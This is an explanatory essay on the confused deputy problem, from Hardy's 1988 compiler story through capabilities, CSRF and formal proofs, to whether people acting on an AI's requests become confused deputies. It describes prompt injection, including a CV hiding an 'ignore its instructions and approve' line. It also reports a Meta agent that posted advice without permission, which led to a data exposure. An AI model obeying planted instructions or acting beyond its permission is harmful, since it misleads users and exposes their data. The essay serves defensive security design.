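# The confused deputy problem and whether it returns when people act on an AI's requests

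## The original problem: a compiler that overwrote the billing file

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with its own authority that a less privileged party leads into misusing it. A deputy is anything that acts for a requester and can do things the requester cannot, so an online service or a person behind a counter can also be one. The deputy is confused when it uses its own authority for the requester's purpose but should not have. The requester makes an ordinary request for something the deputy can do, without breaking in or stealing a password.

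The name dates from 1988, when Norm Hardy, an operating-system designer, published a short account of a compiler that destroyed a company's billing records. Security specialists now treat the problem as an established class of weakness. MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software flaws, describes a product that forwards a request without sufficiently preserving where it came from, so that the product appears to be the source. Interest has revived since companies began to connect AI systems to files, databases and other software, because an AI system can be either the deputy or the party making the request.

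### What happened at Tymshare

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy calls his story nearly true, with inessential details changed. It took place about eleven years before he published it, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operating system protected files much as Unix does.

Customers could run a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into a form the machine can execute. It was in a directory named SYSX, and a customer started it by typing RUN (SYSX)FORT. The customer could also type the name of a file where the compiler would write optional debugging output. Typing that name is called designation, which means specifying what the program should act on.

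Hardy and his colleagues also wanted to know which features of the language people used, so they changed the compiler to record statistics in its own file, (SYSX)STAT, and built that name into its code. The compiler now needed permission to write in SYSX, meaning a direct right recorded by the system. They gave it a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in the directory where it was stored.

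SYSX held other files too, and one of them, (SYSX)BILL, contained the billing information. The accident then ran as follows.

1. A customer who had come to know the name (SYSX)BILL ran the compiler and gave that name as the place for the debugging output.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and requested that it open the file for writing.
3. The operating system found that the compiler had a home files license and that the file lay in its home directory, so it opened the file.
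4. The compiler wrote debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Hardy does not say whether the customer meant harm, but the mechanism works the same either way. The customer had no permission to write to (SYSX)BILL but did have authority over it, if authority means everything a party can bring about, directly or through others who act for it. Every confused deputy depends on this gap between what the system's records permit a party to do and what that party can bring about.

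Hardy looks for a faulty line of code and finds none. The compiler's code for writing debugging output was correct when its author wrote it. It became wrong when somebody added the licence, and to notice this, that person would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler served two masters, because it ran with authority from both the licence and the customer, who lends a program their own authority by running it. (Alan Karp, a security researcher, reports in Karp (2025), *Is this a confused deputy?*, a mailing-list discussion, that people often ask him how the compiler can read the customer's source file. It can because the customer has lent it that authority.) The compiler's developers meant it to write the statistics under the licence and the debugging output under the customer's authority, but the operating system gave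 them no way to specify this. Both operations used the same kind of request, naming a file, and the system allowed the request if either source of authority covered that file.

Later writers call this ambient authority, meaning authority that applies to whatever its holder does, without the holder selecting it for the particular act. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens when the right sort of person walks up to it. This is convenient for people who act only for themselves, but it is a problem for people who run errands for others, because every door that opens for them also opens on every errand.

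In the thread that Miller (2026) opened as *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, Karp says that a confused deputy "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else," a definition he finds most people can follow. Jonathan Shapiro adds in the same thread that the deputy has no way to tie the particular permission it means to use to the particular resource. The addition matters because Karp's definition alone also fits deputies that work as they should. A bank teller uses the bank's permissions on an account that a customer names, and nobody objects so long as the account is the customer's. At Tymshare, the compiler's permission stood in for one that the customer lacked, and no step in the process could have revealed the substitution.

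### Why the obvious repairs fail

Most programmers who hear the story propose that the compiler should check the file name. Hardy considers several versions of this check. The compiler could refuse any file outside the customer's own directory, but customers have good reasons to send output to other directories. It could refuse names that begin with SYSX, but that directory did not exist when the author wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access to it might want debugging output there. It could refuse only (SYSX)BILL, but that is one of several sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever another was added.

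All three checks try to work out from the spelling of a file's name whether the customer may write to that file, but the spelling doesn't contain that information. A more thorough compiler could look up the customer's permissions before writing anything. Karp also objects to this, because in many settings a deputy that learns what a requester may access thereby breaks a policy or even the law. He cites HIPAA, the American statute on medical privacy. He thinks the whole approach wrongly assumes that the deputy has a bug that a careful programmer could remove.

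Another proposal is to narrow the compiler's licence, since it needed only one file in SYSX. If the system used access control lists, in which each resource carries a list of the users or programs that may use it, the staff could put the compiler on the list for (SYSX)STAT and leave it off the list for (SYSX)BILL. This would have saved the billing records, but a customer could still have wiped out the statistics by giving (SYSX)STAT as the place for debugging output. Hardy warns of this in an aside and leaves it as an exercise for the reader to show that access lists do not help. Tyler Close's paper *ACLs don't* argues more generally that access lists cannot produce correct decisions once an interaction involves more than two parties, because the system does not keep the information it needs as a message passes from one party to the next. At Tymshare, the operating system received the compiler's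 request with no record that a customer had chosen the file name.

Hardy and his colleagues also tried to repair the operating system's rules. Each clause that let programs open files in a new kind of situation created security holes in programs that had been safe, and each restriction broke programs that people legitimately used. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for a program to open a file, he needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

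The repair that came closest was a new system call to "switch hats", which let the compiler select one of its two authorities before it opened a file. The compiler would put on the customer's hat to open the debugging file, and a request for (SYSX)BILL under that hat would properly fail. Hardy grants that this stops the attack but objects that it did not generalise. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and nobody saw an obvious way to apply the call to the system's other kinds of authority, which had nothing to do with files. The changes it required also spread through the operating system. In addition, the programmer has to remember the right hat at every point where the program writes.

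### A reference that carries its own permission

Hardy noticed that the compiler needed to know which file to write to and have permission to write there. The customer supplied the file name, the licence supplied the permission, and combining them caused the damage. His solution is to make the two inseparable by using capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and permits its holder to use it. Whoever installs the compiler gives it a capability to the statistics file, and a customer who wants debugging output gives it a capability to the output file. The compiler uses the first for statistics and the second for debugging, so it needs no file names and no licence over SYSX.

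Here is the same attack under both designs.

| Stage | File names and a licence | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | The staff let the compiler write anywhere in SYSX | The staff give the compiler a capability to (SYSX)STAT only |
| The customer's request | The customer types "(SYSX)BILL", which anyone can do | The customer must pass a capability to (SYSX)BILL. They hold none and cannot forge one. **The attack stops here** |
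| Opening the file | The operating system sees the compiler's licence and opens the file | No request arrives that could open the billing file |
| Writing | Debugging output replaces the billing records | The compiler can write debugging output only to a file that the customer could already write to |

The attack fails before the compiler does anything, because the customer has no capability to the billing file. The compiler doesn't have to check whether a file is sensitive or a customer is trustworthy. The statistics file is also safe, because the customer has no capability to it, even though the compiler does.

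An ordinary Unix machine can come close to this. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* use file descriptors, which are numbers that stand for files a program already has open. A small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the compiler the descriptor instead of the file's name. If the launcher runs with only the customer's authority and the customer asks for the billing file, the attack fails when the launcher tries to open it. The operating system still consults an access list, but it checks the customer's permissions instead of the compiler's. Miller and colleagues consider file descriptors close to capabilities but not quite the same, because an access list governs the channel through which one program passes a descriptor to another.

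According to Miller and colleagues, access control lists and capabilities differ in the direction their references point, even though they seem to hold the same information. Permissions can be laid out in a table with a row for each user and a column for each file, where each cell records what that user may do to that file. An access control list is a column, kept with the file, and a user's set of capabilities is a row, kept with the user. Because an access list points from the file to its users, a user needs a separate way to refer to the file. That is the file's name, which anybody can use. A capability points from the user to the file, so it can itself serve as the name.

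They also separate two properties that Hardy's solution combines. The first is the absence of ambient authority, which means a deputy must choose which permission to use each time it acts. This lets the deputy avoid confusion but doesn't guarantee that it will, because it can still try every permission it holds on whatever resource a customer names until one works. The second, stronger property is that nobody can designate a resource without also supplying the permission to use it. This prevents the common form of the problem, in which somebody designates a resource they have no right to use. A badly written program can still misuse a permission it received properly, and Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities do not prevent every confused deputy attack.

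Hardy and his colleagues feared that capabilities would fill most of the machine's storage, but their capability systems usually came out smaller than equivalent systems with access lists, because one mechanism replaced many special-purpose ones. Hardy had a stake in this claim, since he was senior architect at Key Logic and was writing about its own capability system, KeyKOS. He also warned that systems which added capabilities to the older machinery sometimes had the drawbacks of both. Most of the industry did not follow him. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a security company's retelling of the story, notes that every mainstream operating system still uses access control lists.

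Cross-site request forgery is the web's version of the problem with Hardy's compiler. In the example from MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, a customer signs in to a bank and then visits a malicious page. As soon as the page loads, it submits a hidden form to the bank requesting a transfer of 1000 to the attacker. If the browser attaches the customer's cookie, which shows that they have signed in, the bank makes the transfer. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* puts the browser in the compiler's role and treats the cookie as ambient authority. The usual defence is for the bank to put an unguessable value in its own form and refuse requests that lack it. This moves some way towards a capability, since a request must now carry something the attacker does not have. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) still ranks cross-site request forgery third.

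### An AI as deputy and an AI as requester

Recent writing about AI uses "confused deputy" for two arrangements that differ in who holds the access. A few terms help to distinguish them. An agent is an AI model that works in steps and calls software tools, for example to read a file or send a message. The harness is the ordinary software around the model, which passes the model's requests to the tools and asks people for approval. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes it as the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and decides when to stop. An approval prompt is a message that asks a person to allow or refuse one action the agent proposes. Prompt injection is text that somebody plants in material an AI reads and that the AI then treats as an instruction.

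Most of the attention has gone to cases where the AI, like the compiler, has access and an outsider misleads it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve them for interview. He says engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" because they process both instructions and data as text to continue and enforce no boundary between them. Semgrep sees a resemblance to Hardy's licence in software that connects a model to a file system, a database and a command line. The model has access to all of these tools at once, so a sentence in an email can trigger a command that has nothing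 to do with email. Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) applies the term "confused deputy" to a real case, Meta's support assistant, which outsiders talked into using its privileges for them.

In the other arrangement, the AI takes the customer's place. It lacks the access it needs, so it asks someone who has it. Karp's mailing-list discussion began with a small example of this that didn't involve AI. Alice keeps 26 files, one for each letter of the alphabet, and a word belongs in every file whose letter it contains. Bob runs a service that tells her which files to update for a given word. Bob cannot write to any of the files, but if he is malicious, he can name an unrelated file, and Alice will overwrite it with her own permissions. This reverses the roles in Hardy's story, where a person names the file and a program writes to it. Karp thinks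 the vulnerability is essentially the same, but others in the discussion denied that Alice was a confused deputy.

Something close to Karp's case happened at Meta in March 2026. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, a colleague used an AI agent to analyse a technical question that an engineer had posted on an internal forum, and the agent posted a reply without permission. An employee acted on the advice, and for more than two hours engineers without authorisation could see large amounts of company and user data. The advice was flawed, but nothing in the account suggests that anyone had planted it. The agent did not need access to the data, because the employee who followed its advice had enough access to expose it. Approval prompts create the same relation on a smaller scale and far more often. The agent proposes a command, a person allows it, and the harness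 runs it with permissions that the agent could not have used alone. Even this approval is sometimes optional. Semgrep notes that under a common protocol for connecting models to tools, there "SHOULD" be a human in the loop when a tool server requests a model's output, which is a weaker requirement than "MUST".

The main question is whether the confused deputy problem returns when an AI without access asks a person, or another system with broad access, to act for it. Hardy's remedy does not carry over unchanged, because it relies on the requester handing over a reference they already hold, and an agent that asks a person to do what it cannot do has no such reference. In Karp's answer, Alice first gives Bob a capability to each of the 26 files and lets him choose only among those. That works when she can say in advance which files he may pick; otherwise, she has to decide, request by request,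 whether to use her own permission on something he has named.

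## How far capabilities solve the problem for programs

Hardy described a remedy and reported that it worked, but he did not precisely define the problem it was meant to solve. Miller and colleagues later identified which features of capabilities protect a deputy. Rajani and colleagues then defined the problem precisely enough to support proofs, and used their definition to show that capabilities block one way of misusing a deputy but leave at least three others open.

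### Keeping each permission tied to its purpose

Miller and colleagues tell a simplified version of the compiler story, in which the compiler may write to the billing file because it keeps the bills itself. They point out that the compiler had permission to write to that file but went wrong by using the permission for another purpose. A deputy that works for two parties therefore has to keep track of what each of its permissions is for.

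The compiler can do so only if it can tell its permissions apart, which is why Miller and colleagues ask for "no ambient authority". (They use "authority" to mean a permission, or direct right to use a resource.) Even with separate permissions for its own file and the customer's, the compiler is safe only while it keeps track of which is which. Miller and colleagues picture it labelling each permission with its purpose on arrival. To write the label, the compiler needs information about the circumstances in which the permission arrived, and it has none if permissions simply appear among those it holds.

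Their other property, "no designation without authority", creates those circumstances, because the permission also designates the resource and so arrives inside the request it is meant for. It also rules out ambient authority, because a requester chooses which permission to use by naming the resource.

The reverse does not hold, as the certificate system SPKI shows. An SPKI certificate is a signed statement that its holder may use a named resource in a certain way. The holder must choose which certificate to present, so no permission is ambient. But the resource's name is ordinary text in the certificate, and anyone can copy it and send it to a deputy without the certificate. Miller and colleagues grade systems by how well they guard against confused deputies. They rate access control lists "danger", SPKI "better", and systems in which a capability is a reference to a program object "best".

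### When a third party supplies the name

*ACLs don't* argues that access lists fail when a third party is involved. Close (2009) worked through an example of this failure in a message to a web standards mailing list.

A photo website and a printing website keep files with the same storage service. The photo site wants to print photo123, so it asks the printing site to open a print job. The printing site creates a file called job123 at the storage service, gives the photo site permission to write to it, and replies with its address. The photo site then tells the storage service to copy photo123 to that address. If the printing site instead replies with the address of photo456, another of the photo site's own pictures, the photo site sends the same kind of instruction. The storage service checks who sent it, finds that the photo site may write to photo456, and overwrites the picture.

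The printing site supplied only a name, and the photo site inadvertently added the permission. Karp's example of Alice and her 26 files works the same way. The storage service could not have detected the mistake either, because nothing in the instruction showed who had chosen the destination.

Ian Hickson objected in the same exchange that the photo site had trusted potentially hostile input. Close asked him what check it should have made. In this one case, the photo site could refuse any address that belongs to one of its own pictures. But that is the kind of file-name check that Hardy rejected, and it protects only the files that somebody remembered to list. The example shows that the storage service cannot provide the protection if it checks only who sent the request, but it does not prove that a careful site can never protect itself under access lists.

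Close proposes the web-key, a web address that contains an unguessable secret and so works as a capability. A printing site that does not know the web-key for photo456 cannot send it. The messages keep the same format, and the photo site needs no extra checks.

Alternatively, the system could trace the chain of callers to find out who was behind a request. Close, quoted in van Kesteren (2009), replies that a browser cannot trace enough of the chain. Small programs from different authors often run inside a single web page, and the browser can identify only the site the page came from.

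*ACLs don't* attributes clickjacking to the same flaw, and Waterken describes the attack in more detail. An attacker might lay an invisible copy of a victim's email page over a game, so that clicks meant for the game land on the email page's buttons. As with cross-site request forgery, the attacker relies on the victim's cookies. An unguessable secret also defeats this attack, but here it goes in the page's address.

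### A definition that allows proof

To find out whether capabilities help in every case, Rajani and colleagues built a very small programming language. It arranges the parties in an order of authority and gives an owner to every memory location, which can stand for a file. Code may write to a location only if it runs with at least the owner's authority. A program is a series of steps, each with a stated level of authority, and one step is left blank for the attacker to fill with any code.

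Rajani and colleagues gave the language two sets of rules. Under access control, the system checks permission when code writes to a file. Under capabilities, it checks earlier, whenever code computes or receives a reference, so that no code holds a capability it may not use. The two are not equivalent, because a program that stores a reference to someone else's file without using it runs under access control but halts under capabilities. Checking every value would add a lot of overhead in a real system, as they acknowledge, but Firefox does something similar where objects pass between websites.

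By their definition, a program is free from confused deputy attacks if, for each file an attacker might want to change and whatever the attacker does, at least one of the following is true.

1. The attacker has no control over the result. The file ends up with the same contents whatever code the attacker runs.
2. The attacker had no need of a deputy. Running alone, with only their own authority, they could have put those same contents in the file.

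Let *F*(*c*, *r*) be the contents of file *r* when the program finishes, if the attacker ran code *c*. For every *c* and every protected file *r*, either *F*(*c*, *r*) = *F*(*c′*, *r*) for every other attack *c′* that lets the program finish, or some code *c″* leaves *F*(*c*, *r*) in *r* when run with only the attacker's authority.

The definition concerns results, so it doesn't matter who named the file. It also covers only writing. Any code in the language may read through any read capability it holds, so tricking a deputy into disclosing a secret doesn't count as confusing it. The comparison includes only runs that finish, so a system can satisfy it by halting the program as soon as an attack begins. Under this definition, an attacker who only wants to stop the deputy from doing its job has not confused it.

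### Four ways to misuse a deputy

The compiler is their opening example. The customer fills in two slots, a source program and an output file, and the deputy compiles the program into that file. If the customer names a protected file, they control what goes into a file they could not have written to themselves, so both conditions fail. Access control allows this, and capabilities prevent it, as they did in Hardy's redesign.

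In the next example, the attacker supplies only a value. The deputy copies the contents of a public file into a protected one, and the attacker can write to the public file, so they choose what ends up in the protected one. Capabilities don't prevent this, because the deputy is entitled to its capability for the protected file, the attacker is entitled to write to the public one, and no capability passes between them. Rajani and colleagues suggest SQL injection as a real counterpart, in which an attacker slips database commands into text that a web server passes on to a trusted database.

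An attacker can control what the deputy writes to a protected file without supplying the value. Suppose the deputy reads a yes or no from a file that the attacker can write to, then writes 41 to the protected file if the answer is yes and 42 if it is no. Both numbers come from the deputy's own code, but the attacker decides which one is written to the protected file.

The remaining example depends on a leftover capability. The deputy takes whatever capability is in slot A and uses it to write out the contents of slot B. The attacker is allowed to write to both slots. When the program starts, slot A already contains a capability to the protected file. The attacker could not have put it there, since the system would have stopped them, and could not take it out and use it. But they only need to put 42 in slot B, and the deputy will write 42 to the protected file.

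Rajani and colleagues call the compiler's case explicit designation, because the deputy gets the capability from the attacker. They call the other cases implicit designation, because the deputy already has the capability, in its code or in memory, and the attacker influences what the deputy writes with it. Capabilities stop attacks that use explicit designation but none of the three that use implicit designation.

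Whether implicit designation counts as a confused deputy problem depends on the definition. Karp's definition, from the thread that Miller opened, requires somebody other than the deputy to designate the resource. When the attacker supplies a value or a yes or no, the deputy's own code designates the resource, so by Karp's definition the deputy is badly written but not confused. Rajani and colleagues take a diagram in the 2003 paper to suggest that the problem cannot arise where every designation carries permission, but in the surrounding text Miller and colleagues make only the more modest claim about the common form of the attack. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the term. Under either usage, the examples show that capabilities limit which resources a requester can name, but not what a requester can feed to a deputy about resources the deputy already handles.

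### Influence that the deputy means to allow

Taken strictly, the definition also rules out deputies that are working as intended. In Rajani and colleagues' version of the compiler, customers pay for each compilation, and the compiler calculates the charge from the source file and writes it in the billing file. A customer who submits a longer program may get a larger bill. The customer has then influenced a file they could not write to, so both conditions fail, even though the company wants this to happen.

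The solution is endorsement, a deputy's deliberate decision to let a requester influence something the requester could not change directly. A programmer marks the bill-writing step as endorsed, and the revised definition applies only to the stretches of the program between endorsed steps. The definition still covers the attack in which a customer names a protected file as the compiler's output file, because nobody endorsed the step that writes the output. Rajani and colleagues say that the mark distinguishes a confused deputy from one that deliberately serves the attacker's purposes.

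Marking a step as endorsed does not make it safe. The programmer intends the customer to affect the bill only through a formula, but the definition does not check the formula. If a programmer endorsed the step that copies a public file into a protected one, the attacker could still get 42 into the protected file and the program would still pass. The definition finds only influence that nobody decided to allow, so the programmer has to judge whether the allowed influence is wise.

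Every practical system needs such decisions. Research on information flow, meaning how data from one source affects data elsewhere in a program, has a stricter standard called noninterference, under which untrusted data may never affect trusted data. *Compositional Security for Reentrant Applications* (2021) calls this standard too restrictive for building real applications, and defines endorsement as treating information as more trustworthy than its source would suggest. In an operating system, for example, Ren, Chen and colleagues note in *Type-Confusion Security* (2026) that ordinary applications must be able to change the trusted records at the core of the system, and do so every time they make a system call.

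Programs often endorse a choice without anyone having decided that they should. *A Language for Smart Contracts with Secure Control Flow* (2024) gives this explanation for a theft from Dexible, a service for exchanging digital tokens that ran on smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that can hold and transfer assets). The attacker got Dexible to call a token contract and request a transfer. The token contract trusted Dexible, so it moved the tokens. By accepting the call, it also accepted the attacker's choice of which contract Dexible should call, though its programmers had never meant to give outsiders that choice.

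### When capabilities are enough

Rajani and colleagues also prove a positive result. Capabilities prevent every confused deputy attack in their language if two conditions hold:

- outside its endorsed steps, the deputy's code contains no capability to a protected file that the attacker could not write to;
- when the program starts, nothing in memory contains such a capability either.

The proof covers three ways a deputy might get a dangerous capability. The programmer might have written it into the deputy's code, the deputy might find it in memory, or the attacker might hand it over. The conditions rule out the first two, and the capability rules stop the attacker from handing over a capability they may not hold. So no unendorsed step ever writes to a protected file beyond the attacker's reach, which means there is no such write for the attacker to influence.

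Rajani and colleagues call these conditions "extremely strong" and say they leave the language useless for almost all practical purposes. A deputy is useful because it can do things the requester cannot, and the conditions protect it by removing that power everywhere except in the endorsed steps. Hardy's redesigned compiler doesn't meet the conditions. It holds a capability to the statistics file, which customers cannot write to, and customers affect the statistics every time they use a feature of the language it compiles. The theorem covers the compiler only if the programmer endorses the step that records the statistics, and the theorem guarantees nothing about that step.

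The conditions also exclude programs that nobody could attack. Suppose a deputy always writes the number 1 to the same protected file. An attacker can't influence which file it writes to or what it writes, but the deputy still breaks the first condition because its code contains the capability.

### Following every value back to its source

The remaining attacks work through what the deputy writes and when, so Rajani and colleagues turn to provenance tracking, which follows values instead of names. It labels each value with how far the system can trust the sources the value came from. A number written in the deputy's own code gets the highest label. If the program reads a file to produce a value, the value's label can be no higher than the file owner's level. Before an unendorsed step writes to a file, the system checks the label on the value and the label on the reference to the file. If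 either label is below the file owner's level, the program halts.

The attacker's 42 came from a file that the attacker can write to, so it now carries a low label, and the system will not let it into the protected file. The leftover capability fails for the same reason, since the deputy fetched both it and the 42 from slots with a low-ranking owner. But this simple form of tracking misses an attacker who only answers yes or no. In that case, both 41 and 42 come from the deputy's own code and have the highest label, and the attacker's answer is never copied anywhere.

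A fuller version also tracks how the program reached each step. When the program branches on a condition, the system lowers a running label to the level of that condition, applies it to everything written inside the branch, and restores it when the branch ends. The system then treats any write that depends on the attacker's yes or no as influenced by the attacker, and stops it.

| What the attacker does | Access lists | Capabilities | Tracking copied values | Tracking all influence |
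|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a reference to the protected file | Allowed | **Stopped** | **Stopped** | **Stopped** |
| Supplies the value that the deputy writes | Allowed | Allowed | **Stopped** | **Stopped** |
| Answers the yes or no that decides what it writes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | **Stopped** |
| Exploits a capability already in memory | Allowed | Allowed | **Stopped** | **Stopped** |

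Rajani and colleagues prove that, under full tracking, every program in their language is free from confused deputy attacks, apart from its endorsed steps, whatever its code or the initial contents of memory. They do this by proving that full tracking enforces a stronger property, noninterference between endorsements. The theorem applies to a language with numbers, files, branches and loops. To apply it to a real system, an engineer would have to ensure that the system records every route by which one thing can influence another.

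Providing the guarantee takes computing time, because the system must label every value and keep a stack of labels for nested branches. Rajani and colleagues studied the simple version because they expect it to run far more efficiently, but they did not measure the performance of either version.

Tracking also halts programs that do no harm. For example, if a program with authority over two files copies a value from one to the other, and the second file's owner ranks higher, tracking stops the program because the value's label is too low. This happens even though no attacker is present and the program may write to both files. Capabilities would let it run. But the deputy that always writes 1 runs to completion under tracking and does not meet the conditions of the capability theorem, so neither method is simply more permissive than the other. Full tracking is stricter still. It halts even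 a harmless program that reads a file to choose between 41 and 42, if that file's owner ranks below the owner of the file the program writes to.

A programmer can let a harmless program run by endorsing the step that the system would otherwise stop, so stricter tracking means that a working program needs more endorsements. The same need arises in the more general model of *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (Gallo, 2026), which does not depend on any particular programming language. Its basic rule is that authority may shrink but never grow as one event causes another. An action caused by a request can then use only the authority the request already had, which makes a confused deputy impossible. But that rule alone would also stop a compiler from writing a customer's bill, because the customer's request carries no permission for the billing file. Gallo therefore allows events that explicitly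 combine authority from different sources, and the guarantee does not extend across them.

Ren and colleagues look for protection that requires less work from the programmer. They call capabilities the classic solution but consider checks on information flow less prone to error. In their example, a customer calls an exchange contract with an order and a payment function, which the exchange calls to collect the customer's money before it pays out. An attacker passes the exchange's own payment function instead, and the exchange pays the attacker when it should be collecting payment.

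Ren and colleagues check the function when the exchange calls it, because when it arrives the only information about its type comes from the attacker, who may lie. The exchange passes along the fact that an untrusted party chose the call, and its payment function, which accepts only trusted calls, rejects it. A capability system would also stop this attack, because the customer would hold no capability to the exchange's payment function. Ren and colleagues add a proof, checked by computer in the Lean language, that with their run-time checks an attacker who lies about types gains nothing over one who obeys the rules. A programmer can then reason as if every attacker obeyed the rules.

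Even so, attackers can abuse an entry point that the programmer opened to them on purpose. The exchange has to let any customer start a swap, and a swap changes the exchange's trusted records. In a reentrancy attack, the attacker's payment function starts another swap instead of paying, before the first has finished, and then another. The repeated calls push the quoted price in the attacker's favour. *Compositional Security for Reentrant Applications* finds this pattern in all reentrancy attacks, and reports that earlier languages with explicit endorsement do not prevent it. Ren and colleagues stop it with a lock. Once the exchange has begun a swap, it rejects any call from untrusted code back into its trusted code until that swap is complete.

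## The view that a person acting on an AI's request is a confused deputy

In June 2025 Karp posted his example to cap-talk, a mailing list for people who work on capabilities. In it, Alice updates whichever of her 26 files Bob names. Karp traced her accident and the one at Tymshare to the same flaw, the separation of designation from permission, and said that capabilities avoid both accidents. When one reader insisted that reversing the roles made it a different problem, Karp conceded the name but still attributed both accidents to the same flaw.

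The same argument applies if Bob is an AI and Alice is a person instead of a program. The AI cannot write to the file, but the person can, and the AI's words determine which file the person writes to.

Mike Stay, another member of the list, at first proposed that Bob's answer should come with a proof that the files are of the right type for the word, or that Alice should check this herself. Karp answered that people say the same about Hardy's compiler, and that a conventional system has no types that would distinguish these files.

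Under his own remedy, Bob chooses only among capabilities that Alice has given him. If he works on another machine, he sends back the one for the file she should update. That shows that he could have written to the file himself, so he gains nothing by tricking her into it. (The exception is a case where Alice is writing something that Bob should not know.)

This remedy gives the requester a permission it did not have, which is a bigger drawback for an AI than for Bob. A company may have kept its AI from changing anything precisely so that every change to the data would go through a person. To keep that arrangement, the company would have to give the limited set of capabilities to the person instead.

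### What a reference has to check

Stay came to agree that Alice was a confused deputy, but he thought capabilities would protect her less than they protect Hardy's compiler. In his account, each deputy has a condition to maintain. The compiler's file of statistics should contain only statistics, and each of Alice's files should contain only words with that file's letter. A customer holds no capability to the statistics file, so the compiler's condition is safe, but Bob holds capabilities to Alice's files because she gave them to him.

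Suppose the word is "cat". Bob can no longer make Alice overwrite her tax return, but he can send back the capability for file Q, and she will put "cat" there. To prevent this, the capability would have to check the condition as well as identify the file, for instance by refusing any word without a "q". If Alice forgets to build in that check, Stay says, capabilities will not help her. She could give Bob capabilities for only files C, A and T, but then she would already have done the work she wanted from him.

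Karp replied that he was asking only whether Bob could get Alice to write to a file she did not want written, not whether Bob's results were correct. Another participant had compared a malicious Bob to someone who poisons a pizza. Karp was worried about a good pizza going to the wrong room, where Alice's grandmother eats it and cannot digest it. He suggested the name "rights confusion" to separate the problem from ordinary errors, such as a program that returns 4 for 1 + 2. Stay accepted that capabilities are enough if the only worry is a write to the wrong file.

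The worries about a wrong result and a wrong file are harder to separate than this exchange suggests. Writing "cat" to file Q is a wrong result if Alice was willing to risk all 26 files, but a wrong file if she was willing to risk only three others. Her protection depends on how narrowly she can define that set of files before she asks Bob.

### Forty volumes and a task that concerns three

An invented example shows how this works when a person acts for an AI. A company keeps its data on 40 storage volumes. Three belong to a finished test project. Two of these hold scratch data, and the third holds results the company still needs. An administrator wants to free space and asks an AI which of the project's volumes to delete. The AI can read usage reports but cannot change anything. The administrator has permission to delete any of the 40 volumes.

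The AI replies with the name of the payroll volume, perhaps because it misread a report or because somebody planted an instruction in one. The administrator pastes the name into a delete command. The storage system checks that the administrator's login has permission to delete the payroll volume, then deletes the data. The AI had no permission over that volume, but it had authority over it through the administrator, who was willing to paste the name it supplied.

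Now suppose the administrator first opens a session that holds references only to the project's three volumes. The administrator can't use the payroll volume's name to delete it there, because no reference in the session leads to it. Deleting any of the 37 volumes outside the project, or the one with the results, would be a mistake. A bad recommendation could lead the administrator to delete any of those 38 volumes when using the login, but only the results volume when using the session.

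| The AI recommends deleting | Login that covers all 40 | References to the 3 | References to the 3 that also refuse any volume marked "keep" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scratch volume | Deletion succeeds, as it should | Deletion succeeds, as it should | Deletion succeeds, as it should |
| The payroll volume | **Deletion succeeds** | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| The results volume | **Deletion succeeds** | **Deletion succeeds** | Deletion fails, if somebody remembered the mark |

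The last column applies Stay's point. The references alone don't show whether a volume holds results or scratch data, so protecting the results requires a further check that somebody has to think of beforehand.

*The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) explains why the login has to be so broad, using two Unix commands that copy a file. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives the copying program two names to look up, so the program needs permission for every file that a user might name. With "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the shell (the program that reads the user's commands) looks up the names and passes the copying program two open files, which are all it needs. In practice Unix runs both programs with all of the user's permissions, but only the second could work with fewer. An administrator who works from names that an AI supplies is like "cp" and needs permission for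 everything the AI might name.

They apply the same reasoning to people in an organisation, writing that excess authority does little harm if the organisation is small, little is at stake, or its employees are "perfectly non-corruptible and non-confusable". The administrator in the example is honest but can be confused, and so does not meet the last condition.

The session helps only because the administrator could identify the project's volumes without the AI. If the question had been which of the 40 volumes the company no longer needs, nobody could have drawn up a short list without the AI's answer, and a list based on that answer would have included payroll.

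### Choosing a file as a way of granting access to it

Designers of capability systems have worked on the human side of the confused deputy problem for more than twenty years. According to Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, program objects designate things when they send requests to one another, and people do so when they click, drag and select. If selecting something also granted permission to use it, the person would not have to make a separate decision about security.

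Ka-Ping Yee developed this idea for user interfaces. *Aligning Security and Usability* (Yee, 2004) calls the approach "security by designation" and its opposite "security by admonition". Admonition means that the system warns the user or asks for confirmation when a program attempts something. Under designation, the program starts with almost no permissions and gains more through the user's ordinary actions. For example, a sender who attaches a file to an email lets the recipient read it without having to grant permission separately.

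Yee prefers designation because a user who grants access in the course of doing something knows why the program needs it. When the program instead starts the process by prompting the user, the user may not have the context to decide. By this standard, an approval prompt from an AI agent is admonition, because the agent proposes the action and the person only approves or refuses it.

The best-known tool for designation is the powerbox, a file picker that grants access to whatever the user picks. Seaborn (2005), in *Call-return interface for file choosers?*, describes how it works:

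1. An application starts without access to the user's files.
2. When it needs one, it asks a separate, trusted program to show a file picker.
3. The user picks a file.
4. The trusted program gives the application access to that file and no others.

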